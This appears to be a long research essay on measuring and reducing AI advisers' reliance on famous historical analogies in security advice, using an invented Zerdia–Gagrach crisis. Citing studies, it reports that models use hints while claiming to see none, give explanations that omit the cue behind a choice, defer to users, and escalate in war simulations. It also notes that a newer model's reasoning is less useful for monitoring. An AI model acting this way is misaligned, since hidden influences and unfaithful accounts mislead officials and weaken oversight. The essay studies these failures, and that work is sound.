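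Gaddis's classroom practice is more useful here than his prediction. As the interviewer describes it, students take an answer from an AI system, push back, and ask how it knows. The interviewer had also asked ChatGPT who Gaddis was, and it listed his prize, his university and his subject in bullet points. Gaddis replied that a chatbot would miss how accidental his career had been. A summary of the Cuban missile crisis can mislead in the same way if it includes the blockade and the Soviet retreat but omits the luck and the secret trade. A leader might then have a dozen more precedents available, each as oversimplified and misleading as the heroic version of Cuba.

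## How to measure reliance on famous cases

Security advice is hard to score, which helps explain why nobody has published a count of the cases models cite. There is no answer key for whether Zerdia should sell the computers. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) attributes the difficulty to the fact that governments hide what they want and pursue several aims at once, and that nobody can observe what would have happened under a different policy. Governments also keep their diplomatic records and their uses of AI secret, so the most realistic test material is the hardest to get.

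Few researchers have tried to measure how much AI advice relies on famous cases. Pozniak and Sania searched 79,954 records from 2018 to April 2026, mostly titles and abstracts of work on AI and its governance. They picked out candidates with a keyword search, sorted them with a language model, and checked the most relevant by hand. They found 12 papers that evaluated AI on foreign policy, about 0.015% of the total. Five did so directly, including the escalation study by Rivera and colleagues, and seven used strategy games such as *Diplomacy*. None of the 12 titles mentions historical analogy.

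The true number is probably somewhat higher. The CSIS benchmark isn't among the 12, although the paper cites it, and governments may run tests they don't publish. But a check of 500 records that the keyword search had rejected turned up no missed paper of either kind.

Pozniak and Sania suggest breaking foreign policy into small tasks and deciding, for each one, what researchers can score directly, what experts have to judge, and what nobody can settle. With analogies, researchers can count the cases a model cites, and historians can judge how well they fit. The test doesn't have to settle whether the advice was right. Published studies already describe most of the methods needed, but nobody appears to have combined them, and several of the steps below are untested proposals.

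### Choosing the crises

Researchers could test the model on a real crisis that began after its training cutoff, as in the Iran war study. They would have to switch off web search and remove historical comparisons from the news they supply, since Claude apparently took its comparison of the two wars from the news.

The other option is to invent a crisis, which is established practice. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* used six fictional nations. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera et al., 2026) set its scenarios about violations of international law in the future and gave the towns generic names such as "Eastville".

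Even made-up names can carry associations. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) reports that, of eight invented countries, the Chinese model Qwen rated Zhaodong highest and Bretherland lowest, while the French model Mistral rated Bretherland highest. Researchers should therefore test the same crisis with several sets of names and swap the names between the two sides. *MemoReason* (2026), which replaces the names in real documents with fictional ones, is a useful template. Its instructions require several complete sets and rule out names that resemble historical labels, such as "Gallican" or "Bourbon Restoration".

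Two further precautions are proposals. The invented country should be set in the real world, so that its history includes the events of 1938 and the model can cite them in its advice. The leaders in Payne's games had no such past to cite. The writers should also build each crisis from a list of causes (what the attacker wants, what holds it back, who might help) instead of disguising a single past event. Otherwise, a model that names the event has only identified the source of the story, as GPT-5 did with Ahuja and colleagues' stories.

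### Asking, repeating and coding

The first prompt should ask what the government ought to do, without mentioning history. Any historical case in the answer is then a spontaneous analogy. Researchers should ask for parallels only after recording the advice. They should ask both in the same conversation and in a new one, because in the same conversation the model may choose cases that support what it has just recommended. If the model names Abadan on request but never in its advice, it can recall the case but doesn't use it.

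Asking the model afterwards whether Munich influenced its advice would be much less useful. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while using the hint to answer.

Each crisis needs many runs. If Munich appears in 40 of 100 answers, the true rate is probably between about 30% and 50%. More runs would narrow that range only for that crisis, so 30 crises with 100 runs each would reveal more about a model's general habits than one crisis with 3,000 runs.

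Two people should then code each answer independently, without knowing who or what wrote it. They would record each past event and whether the answer uses it to predict an outcome, to judge whether an option is right, or as background, or mentions it only to reject it. A simple count of mentions would miss these differences. In the Iran war study, it would have treated Claude's rejection of the 2025 precedent as reliance on it. Words such as "appeasement" and "madman" would go in a separate category.

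Evaluators should also read the reasoning that many models produce before they answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open-weight models followed misleading hints in multiple-choice questions. In 55.4% of these cases, the reasoning contained words related to the hint but the answer did not. The reverse happened in 0.5%. The share of cases in which only the reasoning mentioned the hint ranged from about 20% to 95% across models. Young searched for keywords, so the search could have missed paraphrases. Still, a model might well mention Munich in its reasoning and then give the official a purely strategic argument.

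### Blind ratings and a human baseline

Historians would rate how well each case fits the crisis, from 0 to 10, without knowing who proposed it. The cases would come from models, from human experts and from a random draw of past crises, all in mixed order. The historians would also note any difference between the two situations that could change the outcome. Abboud and colleagues used blind rating on a small scale, with two people scoring 50 pairs of answers without seeing the scores from a judge model. Applying it to analogies is new. (Li and colleagues' automatic similarity score is a poor substitute, since it penalises shared words.)

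Historians know far more about Munich than about Abadan, which could bias their ratings in either direction. Giving them a one-page account of every case in the same format would reduce this problem. They will also disagree, as they do about whether the delay in 1938 helped Britain. Researchers should publish the spread of ratings and check whether their conclusions hold for the cases the historians agree on.

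Human experts should receive the same briefings and questions, in the same order, to provide a baseline. *Human vs. Machine* recruited national security experts for its simulation, so this is feasible. Pozniak and Sania also recommend testing people who work with a model, which would show whether an official with a chatbot considers more cases than an official alone.

### How concentrated the choices are

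Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each citing one case.

| Case | Times cited | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | 40 | 0.40 | 0.160 |
| Cuba | 30 | 0.30 | 0.090 |
| Vietnam | 10 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Twenty others, once each | 20 | 0.01 each | 0.002 in total |
| Total | 100 | 1.00 | 0.262 |

The top three cases account for 80% of the answers. That figure is easy to understand, but it would be the same whether the three were equally common or Munich made up nearly all of the 80%. The sum of the squared shares, which is 0.262 here, would be higher if Munich dominated. This sum is the chance that two answers picked at random cite the same case, if the same answer can be picked twice. Economists use it to measure how far a few firms dominate a market.

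Dividing 1 by 0.262 gives the effective number of cases, about 3.8. The model used 23 different events, but its choices are as concentrated as if it had used roughly four equally often.

The effective number of cases depends on how many answers are counted. Thirty experts who each name one case can't produce a figure above 30, so researchers should compare them with random batches of 30 model answers. They should also report how often answers cite no case, because a model that rarely mentions history gives a different kind of advice from one that always mentions Munich.

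A low effective number for a single crisis isn't necessarily a fault. A model that cites Abadan in all 100 answers about a nationalised canal scores 1, and may be right every time. A bigger worry is the same cases dominating when the crises have different causes. Researchers can check for this by calculating the effective number for each crisis and then for all the answers together. If the combined number is barely higher than the typical number for one crisis, the model is using the same few cases regardless of the crisis.

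### Separating fame from fit

A statistical model can estimate how much fame and fit each contribute to the choice of a case:

chance of citing a case ∝ exp(*a* × fame + *b* × fit)

Fit is the historians' average rating. Fame is the base-10 logarithm of how often the case appears in a large body of text, so one extra point means ten times as many mentions. Researchers would estimate *a* and *b* from the cases the model chose and those it did not. Such choice models are standard in statistics, but using one for historical analogies is a proposal.

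Suppose, using invented numbers, that *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.5. A government has nationalised a foreign company, and historians rate Abadan 8 and Munich 4 as parallels. Munich has a hundred times as many mentions, so it scores 2 points higher on fame, which multiplies its chances by exp(1 × 2), or about 7.4. Abadan scores 4 points higher on fit, which multiplies its chances by exp(0.5 × 4), also about 7.4, so the model is equally likely to cite either. If fame had no effect, the model would be about seven times as likely to cite Abadan as Munich.

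Dividing *a* by *b* gives 2 in this example, so ten times as many mentions make up for two points of fit. This ratio is a good way to compare models with people because it should stay about the same when an adviser answers more erratically, even though *a* and *b* both fall. If the experts' ratio is also 2, the model relies on famous cases no more than they do.

Any estimate of how much a model relies on famous cases depends on the list of cases it could have chosen. That list should include a random sample of past crises as well as the events that models or experts cited, because cited events alone would leave out cases that everyone overlooked. The crises the model is asked about must also include some for which the most famous case is not the best fit. Otherwise, no statistical method could separate the effect of fame from the effect of fit.

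### Swapping an irrelevant cue

The choice model measures association, so to show that a detail in the prompt causes a model to choose a case, researchers have to change that detail. A cue-swap version of Gilovich's experiment would add a hall with a neutral name to Winston Churchill Hall and Dean Rusk Hall, and compare both the actions models recommend and the cases they cite. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* found that country names also change models' advice, but they are less suitable cues because a different country sometimes justifies different advice.

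Cue swaps have produced clear effects in disaster response. Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, showed 27 models satellite images and asked whether any buildings were damaged. In images taken before a disaster, when every building was intact, the models wrongly reported damage 7.4% of the time when the prompt named no place and 12.6% when it named the place shown. The rate was 2.5% when the prompt named a different place with no well-known disaster.

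The names also affected decisions. The models had one rescue team to send to either an intact site or a damaged one. They sent it to the intact site 10.6 percentage points more often when that site had the disaster-linked name and the damaged site had the neutral one than when the names were swapped.

In a photograph-reading task, a disaster-linked place name raised false alarms by 5.2 points compared with no place name, and by about 10 points compared with a neutral one. This isn't evidence about historical analogies, but it shows why a security version of the experiment needs both a neutral cue and a condition with no cue.

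Chen and colleagues' results also suggest that counting mentions may be a crude way to measure fame. Across ten open models, the size of the effect correlated at 0.55 with the models' knowledge of the disaster, but at only 0.24 with how often the disaster appeared in web text. Researchers studying analogies should therefore also test each model's knowledge of Munich and Abadan.

Any edit to a prompt is likely to change the answers somewhat. Abboud and colleagues measured this by rewording only the opening sentence, and the answers differed. Swapping the countries added a further 1.24 points on their 15-point scale of unequal treatment. Likewise, the effect of Winston Churchill Hall is what remains after subtracting the effect of harmless rewording.

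Researchers can then check whether the model's explanation mentions the cue. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) presents a general method that compares how much a detail changes a model's answers with how often its explanations cite that detail. In one example, GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job and preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it still preferred the woman 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but researchers can still use the method on newer models. If the name of a hall changed a model's advice and no explanation mentioned the hall, an official reading the advice could not detect the influence.

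### Removing the analogy

The simplest way to test whether an analogy affects the advice is to forbid the model to mention past events, or to replace Munich with another case. If the model recommends refusing the sale about as often in every version, the analogy probably had little effect. But the result is only suggestive. A ban may stop the model from writing "Munich" without removing what it learned from the many texts that draw a lesson from Munich, and a substitute case brings its own arguments.

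Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, used a more precise method on maths problems. They cut off a model's working just before a particular step, had the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. They then did the same from just after the step, and measured the step's importance as the difference between the two rates. In one solution, the model twice wondered whether it had made an error, in sentences that looked almost alike. One sentence made no difference, and the other raised the rate from about 52% to 94%.

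In the Zerdia example, researchers would cut off the model's reasoning just before the sentence about Munich and have the model continue many times, both with and without that sentence. If 60% of the continuations without the sentence recommended refusing the sale, and 95% of those with it did, the sentence would have had a large effect. A small difference would be ambiguous, because if the model nearly always brings up Munich, most of the continuations without the sentence will mention Munich anyway. The two rates will then be close even if the advice depends entirely on the analogy.

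*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by regenerating the text until an idea stays out of it. In one of its tests, sentences in which a model declared a motive were easy to eliminate and had almost no effect on its decision, while sentences that set out a plan were harder to eliminate and had more effect. A model's references to Munich could behave like either kind. *Thought Branches* also found that sentences pasted in from elsewhere had small and unstable effects compared with those the model had produced itself at that point. An experimenter who inserts "Abadan is a better parallel" by hand may therefore underestimate how much a different analogy would matter.

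This method requires researchers to see a model's full reasoning and restart it from the middle. Open-weight models allow both, but users of many commercial models see only a summary. Outside researchers may have to rely on bans and substitutions to study the models officials are most likely to use.

### Why reading the reasoning is not enough

Reading a model's reasoning and noting where the Munich analogy seems to settle the matter would take much less work. Du and colleagues tested whether other models could identify the important steps by reading. Even the best judge model without special training fell far short of the achievable score. Training helped a good deal when the original answer was wrong, but much less when it was right.

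Du and colleagues also gave a small model 100 moral judgements, with and without a cue suggesting the answer. The share of responses containing at least one step that made a real difference fell from 58% without the cue to 15% with it. A president's remark that a crisis is "another Munich" is a similar cue, so the argument a model writes in response may add little to a conclusion the prompt has already fixed. Larger models might behave differently.

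A cue can also influence an answer without any single sentence being decisive. Macar and colleagues studied cases in which a model followed a hint without mentioning it, and found that the hint's influence built up gradually. The model's reasoning included slightly different facts and fewer expressions of doubt, with the word "Wait" appearing 30% less often. They call this "nudged reasoning". A cue that suggests Munich could similarly affect which risks a model lists and how much weight it gives an offer to negotiate, even if it never names the case.

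A model's written reasoning can still be useful when researchers examine many answers together. When Macar and colleagues changed only the name on a CV, the kinds of sentences in the model's reasoning statistically accounted for an average of 77.5% of the effect on its decisions. Researchers who compare hundreds of answers might therefore find traces of a cue that they couldn't detect in any single answer. Such traces could become harder to find, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's.

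### Testing for the six human errors

Each of the errors that historians and psychologists have found in people has a corresponding test.

| Error | What to measure | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| First case to mind | Rating of the case in the advice, compared with the best of ten the model lists on request | The case in the advice rates about as highly as the best on the list |
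| Surface match | Change in cases and advice after a cue swap | No more change than after harmless rewording |
| Ignored differences | Change in advice after researchers alter one causal fact | The model drops the analogy or changes its advice when the new fact undermines it |
| Too few cases | Effective number of cases, and cases per answer | The model's figures match or exceed the experts' |
| Persistence against evidence | How often the model keeps an analogy after a sound objection and after an empty one | It drops the analogy after the sound objection and keeps it after the empty one |
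| Use as justification | Change in advice when the analogy stays out of the text | The advice changes |

Testing whether a model's advice accounts for differences between a crisis and the famous case it cites requires two versions of each crisis. For example, Gagrach might want only the computers in one version and want to conquer Zerdia in the other. A model that cites Munich and advises refusal in both has failed to account for Gagrach's aim, the fact that matters most. This test is better than counting the differences an answer lists, because a model can list a difference without adjusting its advice.

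The test of persistence needs both a sound objection and an empty one, because models tend to agree with users. The sound objection would resemble Ball's memorandum on Korea, with specific differences that bear on the outcome. The empty one would be just as long and confident, but irrelevant. A model that abandons the Munich analogy no matter which objection it gets hasn't shown that it can weigh evidence.

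The last row works differently from the others, because an analogy that changes the advice can do more harm if it fits badly.

### How the results could mislead

Having a language model rate the fit of each case is faster and cheaper than using historians, but the judge may have the same bias as the model it is judging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judge models mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given it themselves. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites evidence that judges may prefer familiar text to better text. A judge whose own first analogy would be Munich could easily rate Munich too highly.

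Abboud and colleagues checked their judge model against people and a second judge model, and had both models rescore some answers with the countries' names hidden. Hiding names helps less with Munich, which is recognisable from almost any description. It is safer to have models find the cases in each answer, which people can check quickly, and have historians rate how well the cases fit. If a judge model has to rate fit, researchers should compare its ratings with historians' separately for famous and obscure cases, because it could agree well with historians on average and still favour the famous ones.

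Small changes in wording can obscure the differences researchers want to measure. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) tested how models label reports of violence in West Africa. Adding information about a report's origin changed 36.7% of Olmo's labels and 6.7% of Gemma's, though the samples were small. Researchers testing models' use of analogies should therefore use several versions of each question and publish the results for all of them. If one model cites Munich 10 percentage points more often than another, but rewording the question changes both rates by 20, the ranking is unreliable.

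Famous cases sometimes fit best, so a model that keeps citing Munich may be giving good advice. Researchers can learn the most from crises in which the famous case fits badly and an obscure one fits well. But a test using only these crises would exaggerate how often a preference for famous cases does harm. Researchers would also need an ordinary sample of recent crises to find out how often the famous case is the wrong one.

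## Ways to get better analogies from an AI adviser

Nobody appears to have tested a remedy for bad historical analogies in AI advice on national security, so the available evidence is indirect. It comes from experiments with models on other tasks, studies of people forecasting conflicts, and procedures that two Harvard professors wrote for officials in the 1980s.

The simplest remedy would be to tell the model to leave history out, but this would exclude useful analogies along with misleading ones. In October 1962, a ban on analogies would have excluded Munich, but also Pearl Harbor, which helped persuade Kennedy not to start with an air strike. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024), a US Army historian's response to a fellow historian who had warned policymakers against drawing too many lessons from the past, argues against leaving history out when the advisers are human. Donato says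 leaders would be worse off without such lessons because nothing can sufficiently replace them. With a model, a ban may also hide the lesson of Munich without removing its influence on the advice, so the official would get the same advice without the comparison that might have led them to question it.

### Neustadt and May's checklist

*Thinking in Time*, the book in which Neustadt and May criticised the swine flu programme, also sets out nearly a dozen procedures for using history more carefully. Three of them are easy to turn into instructions for a model. Before discussing what to do, officials list what they know, what is unclear and what they are presuming. When someone offers an analogy, they list its likenesses to the present case and its differences. According to Donato, May thought they needed more discussion if they had fewer than three of either. They also ask what new evidence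 would change a presumption. Neustadt and May call this "Alexander's question", after a public health expert who asked it about the swine flu plan in 1976.

The procedures target three of the human errors: seizing the first case to mind, ignoring differences, and keeping an analogy after the evidence has turned against it. An official could give a model Zerdia's crisis with these instructions:

1. Before recommending anything, sort the claims in the briefing into known, unclear and presumed.
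2. For each past event you rely on, give at least three likenesses and three differences, and mark any difference that could change the outcome.
3. For each presumption your advice depends on, name the evidence that would change it.

A good answer would list as known that Gagrach fired missiles and that they missed. It would list as unclear whether Gagrach could improve its aim without help. It would list as presumed that Gagrach wants the computers, because Zerdia's government inferred this from the attack. The first instruction is already useful because it identifies this inference, on which the whole case for a sale depends.

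If the model then brought up Munich, its lists might look like this:

| Likenesses | Differences |
|---|---|
| An aggressive state threatens a smaller neighbour | Hitler said what he wanted, and Gagrach has not |
| The smaller state would give something up for a promise of peace | Britain and France pressed Czechoslovakia to concede, while Zerdia can decide for itself |
| The concession could make the next attack easier | Czechoslovakia could not give up the border and keep its defences, while Zerdia might sell computers that cannot guide missiles |

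The last difference could change the outcome, and it suggests an option that the Munich analogy hides. It also helps answer Alexander's question. If Gagrach turned down computers that were useless for weapons, Zerdia would have reason to doubt that it wanted computers for their own sake, and should put its effort into defence.

The evidence that these procedures help people consists of case histories. Donato points to Kennedy's advisers, who examined comparisons with Suez and the Berlin blockade of 1948–49 and dropped them. But they did this more than twenty years before the book appeared, so their care is not evidence that a checklist makes people careful. Johnson's government went to war even though Ball had given it an excellent list of differences between Korea and Vietnam.

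### Whether a checklist changes a model's answer

A model can fill in every heading and still recommend what it would have recommended without them. Nemkova and Indukuri (2026), in *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, tested something close to this in conflict forecasting. They gave a model, Llama 3.3 70B, data on 310 situations in Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine, and asked whether deaths over the next two weeks would exceed 130% of the recent level. They compared six ways of asking, scoring each on a combination of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect.

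| What the model did before its final forecast | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.278 |
| Reflected freely | 0.297 |
| Answered five diagnostic questions | 0.296 |
| Answered them and named its type of uncertainty | 0.304 |
| Took a follow-up step matched to a randomly assigned type | 0.338 |
| Took a follow-up step matched to the type it had named | 0.379 |

The five questions resemble Neustadt and May's, since they covered topics such as how recent the evidence was and the best counterargument. Scores were no higher with them than with free reflection. Scores rose only when each type of uncertainty led to its own next step, such as comparing conflicting sources one by one.

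The gains in the last two rows are uncertain. The differences from ordinary reflection were not statistically significant, and in 12 new countries the full system scored slightly below it (0.280 against 0.290). With GPT-4o, the random version beat the matched one. Some of the benefit may therefore come from making the model do something different, even if it isn't the right thing.

Still, the result suggests requiring the model to act on what it enters in the checklist. If it marks a difference that could change the outcome, it would have to drop the case or explain why its advice still holds. If its advice depends on a presumption, it would have to write a second recommendation in case the presumption is false. For Zerdia, it would write one plan that assumes Gagrach wants computers and another that assumes it wants Zerdia itself.

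The wording of the instructions matters too. In *Self-Reflection Makes Large Language Models Safer, Less Biased, and Ideologically Neutral*, Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024) had small models, now well out of date, review their own answers to medical exam questions. Telling a GPT model to reflect critically raised its accuracy from 62.1% to 63.7%, but the same instruction lowered a Gemini model's accuracy from 55.6% to 43.4%. Asking the GPT model to check whether its answer was wrong lowered its accuracy to 52.5%. On maths problems, when models changed more of their wrong answers, they also tended to change more of their right ones. Similarly, a model told to look for differences between a historical case and the current one might reject a good analogy.

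### Looking past the first case

If the model has proposed only Munich, a checklist cannot supply Abadan as an alternative. The self-reflection method of Li and colleagues is meant to widen the search. One component proposes five past events, and a check against Wikipedia removes any invented ones. Another component then either picks the best event or returns the list with comments for a new attempt.

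On the general events, which have no accepted parallel, this method raised GPT-3.5's score from 3.69 to 3.93 and Llama's from 3.73 to 3.91, compared with naming one event directly. Little of the gain came from the loop itself, since using summaries and a single list of ten candidates had already produced scores of 3.83 and 3.90. The loop could add little because the models sent the list back in only about 10% of cases. They accepted the list just as often when it contained a single candidate. Forcing two rounds of reflection before the model could answer raised the score to 4.03, but forcing five lowered it to 3.85.

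The method tries to avoid parallels that repeat the countries or people in the question, but this does nothing to discourage famous cases. For security advice, it would be better to tell the model to reject cases whose causes differ from those in the question, whatever countries or people they involve. The Wikipedia check is worth keeping, but it only confirms that an event took place, and the model can still be wrong about why it ended as it did.

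Officials could also search old documents instead of relying on a model's memory. Franklin, Silcock and colleagues (2024), in *News Déjà Vu*, built a tool that searches a collection of historical newspapers for the article most similar to a modern news story. It first blanks out the names of people, places and organisations, so that a story about Egypt doesn't simply match other stories about Egypt. It then looks for the closest match in meaning, much as Li and colleagues' retrieval program did. The tool matched a 2023 report on OpenAI's plans for handling dangerous AI with a 1950 story about a "mechanical brain" that might make people obsolete.

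A reader labelled the main topics of 350 randomly chosen modern articles and their matches, and the topics agreed in 85.7% of pairs. A shared topic is not enough for a good analogy, since every seizure of a foreign company has the same topic, however it ended. Franklin and colleagues themselves warn that similar language may describe quite different events.

Blanking out names is meant to prevent matches based on superficial details, but it removes only some of those details. In Gilovich's experiment, it would have hidden the name Winston Churchill Hall but left the boxcars. Newspaper reporters usually write about a crisis before anyone knows how it will end, which protects the reader from hindsight, but someone still has to look up the outcome. The large newspaper collection that Franklin and colleagues use is American, and an official in Cairo might want a different one.

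Users could also remove the country names from the question itself. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) gave four AI agents an invented set of historical cases, expert assessments and simulation results, and asked whether an attack on an island in 2028 would probably succeed. The data were identical every time, but the countries were named as China and Taiwan, Turkey and Cyprus, or "state A" and "island polity B". The agents generally rated success as more likely when the attacker was Turkey than when it was China, in line with beliefs they had expressed before seeing any data. Their estimates for the anonymous version tended to fall in between. GPT-5.6 Sol was an exception, giving much the same yes-or-no answer whatever the names.

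This is the most relevant evidence for hiding names, since it involves a security question and historical cases. But names also carry information. If the prompt doesn't say that the island is Taiwan, the advice can't account for what the US Navy would do. It is probably best to ask both with and without names. If the advice changes, the official can ask which fact about the real countries justifies the change.

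### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues, who traced repetitive answers to raters' preference for familiar text, also proposed a remedy that any user can put in a prompt. Instead of asking for one response, the user asks for five, each with its probability. To get more unusual answers, the user adds that each should have a probability below 10%.

Asking an AI adviser for several analogies with probabilities would target both the reliance on too few cases and the narrowing that preference training may cause. On the poem test, the diversity score after preference training was 10.8% for ordinary requests and about 30% for requests for several poems with probabilities. Larger models gained more than small ones. Answer quality dropped when Zhang and colleagues asked for too many answers at once, so several requests for a few precedents each may work better than one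 request for fifty.

They did not test the method on history or security, and it may help less there. When they asked a model to name US states with probabilities, the proportions came close to how often each state appears in a large sample of training text, so the method seems to recover roughly what the model had learned before preference training. If the training text mentions Munich far more than Abadan, the recovered answers will too. In the earlier invented example, preference training raised Munich from 30% to 62% of answers. A perfect recovery would only bring it back to 30%, still ahead of every other case.

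Asking for probabilities may not be necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* compared requests with and without them on simple questions. GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the valid answers when asked only for up to 100 answers, and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model did slightly better with probabilities, at 93.8% against 92.4%. *DIVERGE* (2026) reports unsatisfactory results from simply adding prompts for variety to systems that answer from retrieved documents. This matters because officials will often supply their own documents.

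An official could also misread a "30%" next to Munich as the chance that Munich fits the crisis. The figure may not even match how often the model would cite Munich if asked repeatedly, because describing a spread of answers and producing one are different abilities, as the title of *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) indicates.

Asking a model for improbable answers brings up less famous cases, which may well fit worse. Models also tend to be less reliable on obscure facts, and an official is less likely to notice a mistake about Abadan than one about Cuba. Someone therefore has to compare the cases on a long list before relying on any of them.

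### Rating the cases before drawing the lesson

Experts are surprisingly poor at predicting what the parties to a conflict will do. *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices for eight real conflicts, and found that the experts' unaided judgement was little better than the novices'.

In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) tested a procedure for forecasting from experts' analogies. Each expert listed analogies, rated how similar each was to the target case, and matched each analogy's outcome to one of the target's possible outcomes. An administrator, not the expert, derived the forecast from these answers. Accuracy was 46%, against 32% for unaided experts, who did little better than chance. Accuracy was 60% among experts who thought of at least two analogies and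 had direct experience of the closest one.

That last figure may overstate the benefit of having two analogies and relevant experience, because Green and Armstrong did not choose at random who would have them, and those people may have been better forecasters anyway. A model could help an official find a second analogy, but it can't supply the experience. The study also covered only eight conflicts, and it tested predictions of decisions, which are easier to score than advice on them.

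A version for Zerdia might look like this, with invented ratings out of 10:

| Source case | Similarity | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Britain sells jet engines to the Soviet Union, 1946–47 | 8 | Soviet engineers copied them for fighters that flew against Western aircraft in Korea |
| Munich, 1938 | 6 | Germany took most of what remained of Czechoslovakia |
| Finland delivers ships and machinery to the Soviet Union as reparations, 1944–52 | 4 | Finland stayed independent |

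If the administrator's rule is to follow the most similar case, the forecast is that Gagrach will use the computers to improve its weapons. Setting the ratings and the rule before reaching a conclusion makes it harder to add an analogy to a decision already made. The procedure fails if the official sees the forecast the ratings produce and then changes them. Hiding the outcomes from whoever rates the cases would help with the jet engines, but hardly with Munich, because its outcome is so well known.

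A base rate counts outcomes across a whole class of cases and is meant to reduce reliance on one or two vivid ones. USIP's *Using Quantitative and Qualitative Models to Forecast Instability* describes how experts' failure to predict major events led policymakers to look for statistical models. But somebody still has to decide which cases belong in the class. Belfer Center's *Applied History* (2026) repeats a count by the political scientist Graham Allison, who found 16 cases in five centuries in which a rising power confronted a ruling one, 12 of which ended in war.

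Twelve of the 16 rivalries on Allison's list ended in war, a rate of 75%, but with so few cases the statistical uncertainty alone runs from about 50% to 90%. The choice of cases adds more uncertainty. If the list missed four rivalries that ended peacefully, including them would lower the rate to 60%. Only two rivalries on the list began after 1945, and both ended without a war, so an adviser who counts only the nuclear age gets a rate of zero. A model asked about the United States and China could cite any of these figures and sound rigorous.

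The agents in Yang's experiment could decide, for example, whether to use only recent historical cases and how far to trust each source. In a medical version of the experiment, Yang told one agent more precisely what to estimate and which variables to treat with caution. The effect of the labels on its conclusions shrank from 88 percentage points to 54, which is still large. An official who wants a base rate should therefore define the class of cases before seeing the count, and ask how a different definition would change the rate. Nobody appears to have measured whether giving a model base rates from a dataset of past crises improves its advice.

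### Who proposes, who objects and who chooses

A natural division of labour is for the AI to propose many cases and people to choose among them. Puranam and colleagues recommend this, but their evidence is weak because GPT-4 tended to claim both stories. Newer large models are fairly good at ranking short stories by their lessons, so there is less reason than in 2024 to exclude them from the choice. The stronger reason to have people choose is that officials may know things about the present crisis that are not in the prompt, such as what Gagrach's ambassador said last week.

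A leader given ten precedents can pick the one that supports what they already want to do. They can cite Munich to refuse the sale or Finland to approve it, and add that the AI suggested the analogy. Carter's advisers already had different analogies for different policies without AI. A short list is safer than a long one, especially if it must include the strongest precedent for the opposite policy and the official must write down why that precedent doesn't apply. This rule is a proposal and has not been tested.

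An official can also get competing analogies by having the crisis described from each side. Li and colleagues found that a model may offer a different parallel when an event is described from the other side, which is a weakness if the official supplies only one account. The official can use this by asking the model to describe the crisis as Zerdia sees it and then as Gagrach sees it, and to offer a parallel for each. If both descriptions lead to the same case, the official at least knows that the slant of the briefing didn't produce it. Officials inclined to over-rely on AI may still accept whichever case comes first, so the order should vary.

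Another option is to have a second model argue against the analogy by pointing out differences the adviser ignored. This would give every official a critic like George Ball. But the critic may share the adviser's blind spots. *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Han, Zhang and Yang, 2026), a theoretical paper, argues that when the same system produces an answer and checks it, the check can repeat and even amplify the error. Human thinking has the same weakness, but other people and events keep interrupting it.

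Using a different model to check the first model's analogies helps only if the two make different errors, and the evidence is discouraging. Jiang and colleagues found that different models give similar answers to open questions. Models acting as judges also tend to accept wrong answers they would have given themselves. If both models were trained on the same columns about Munich, the second may correct the dates without questioning the usual lesson.

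Han and colleagues argue that self-checking is reliable only when it is tied to something outside the model. For analogies, that could mean giving the critic a historian's account of the source case, or a dossier on a rival case that the first model did not mention. For example, a critic given a history of the Abadan crisis could raise points about Suez that it might not have recalled unaided.

A critic that objects to everything is no use either. When Liu and colleagues asked a GPT model to check whether its answer was wrong, its accuracy fell by nearly ten percentage points, evidently because it abandoned correct answers. An official can guard against this by having the critic attack the strongest rival case as well. If its objections to Abadan are as strong and as general as its objections to Munich, they don't help the official choose between them.

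### Settings and prompts that reduce escalation

Elbaum and Panter ran the best test of remedies in a security setting, though they studied whether ordinary users could stop models from escalating in crisis simulations, not how to get better analogies. They reran the neutral scenario from Rivera and colleagues' study with a small model, Mistral 7B. They added short passages to the prompt and lowered the temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. They ran each version ten times.

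| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | not given | 8% |
| Reflect on balancing aims against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Reflect on ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

With the last prompt, the model took no nuclear actions. These are big effects for fewer than 50 extra words. But the study used one small model, and it did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a country that gave in to every demand would have scored very well.

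The summary of research had much less effect than the instructions to reflect, which fits Nemkova and Indukuri's finding that a model needs instructions for using a concept as well as the concept itself. These results don't show that a similar prompt would fix analogies, because the most effective instruction came close to asking for the result that Elbaum and Panter were measuring. A model told to look for ways to de-escalate may well cite Kennedy's secret trade instead of Munich, but it would do so whether Gagrach wanted computers or wanted to conquer Zerdia. That would be a new bias in the choice of cases, and it could be fatal for Zerdia if Gagrach wanted conquest.

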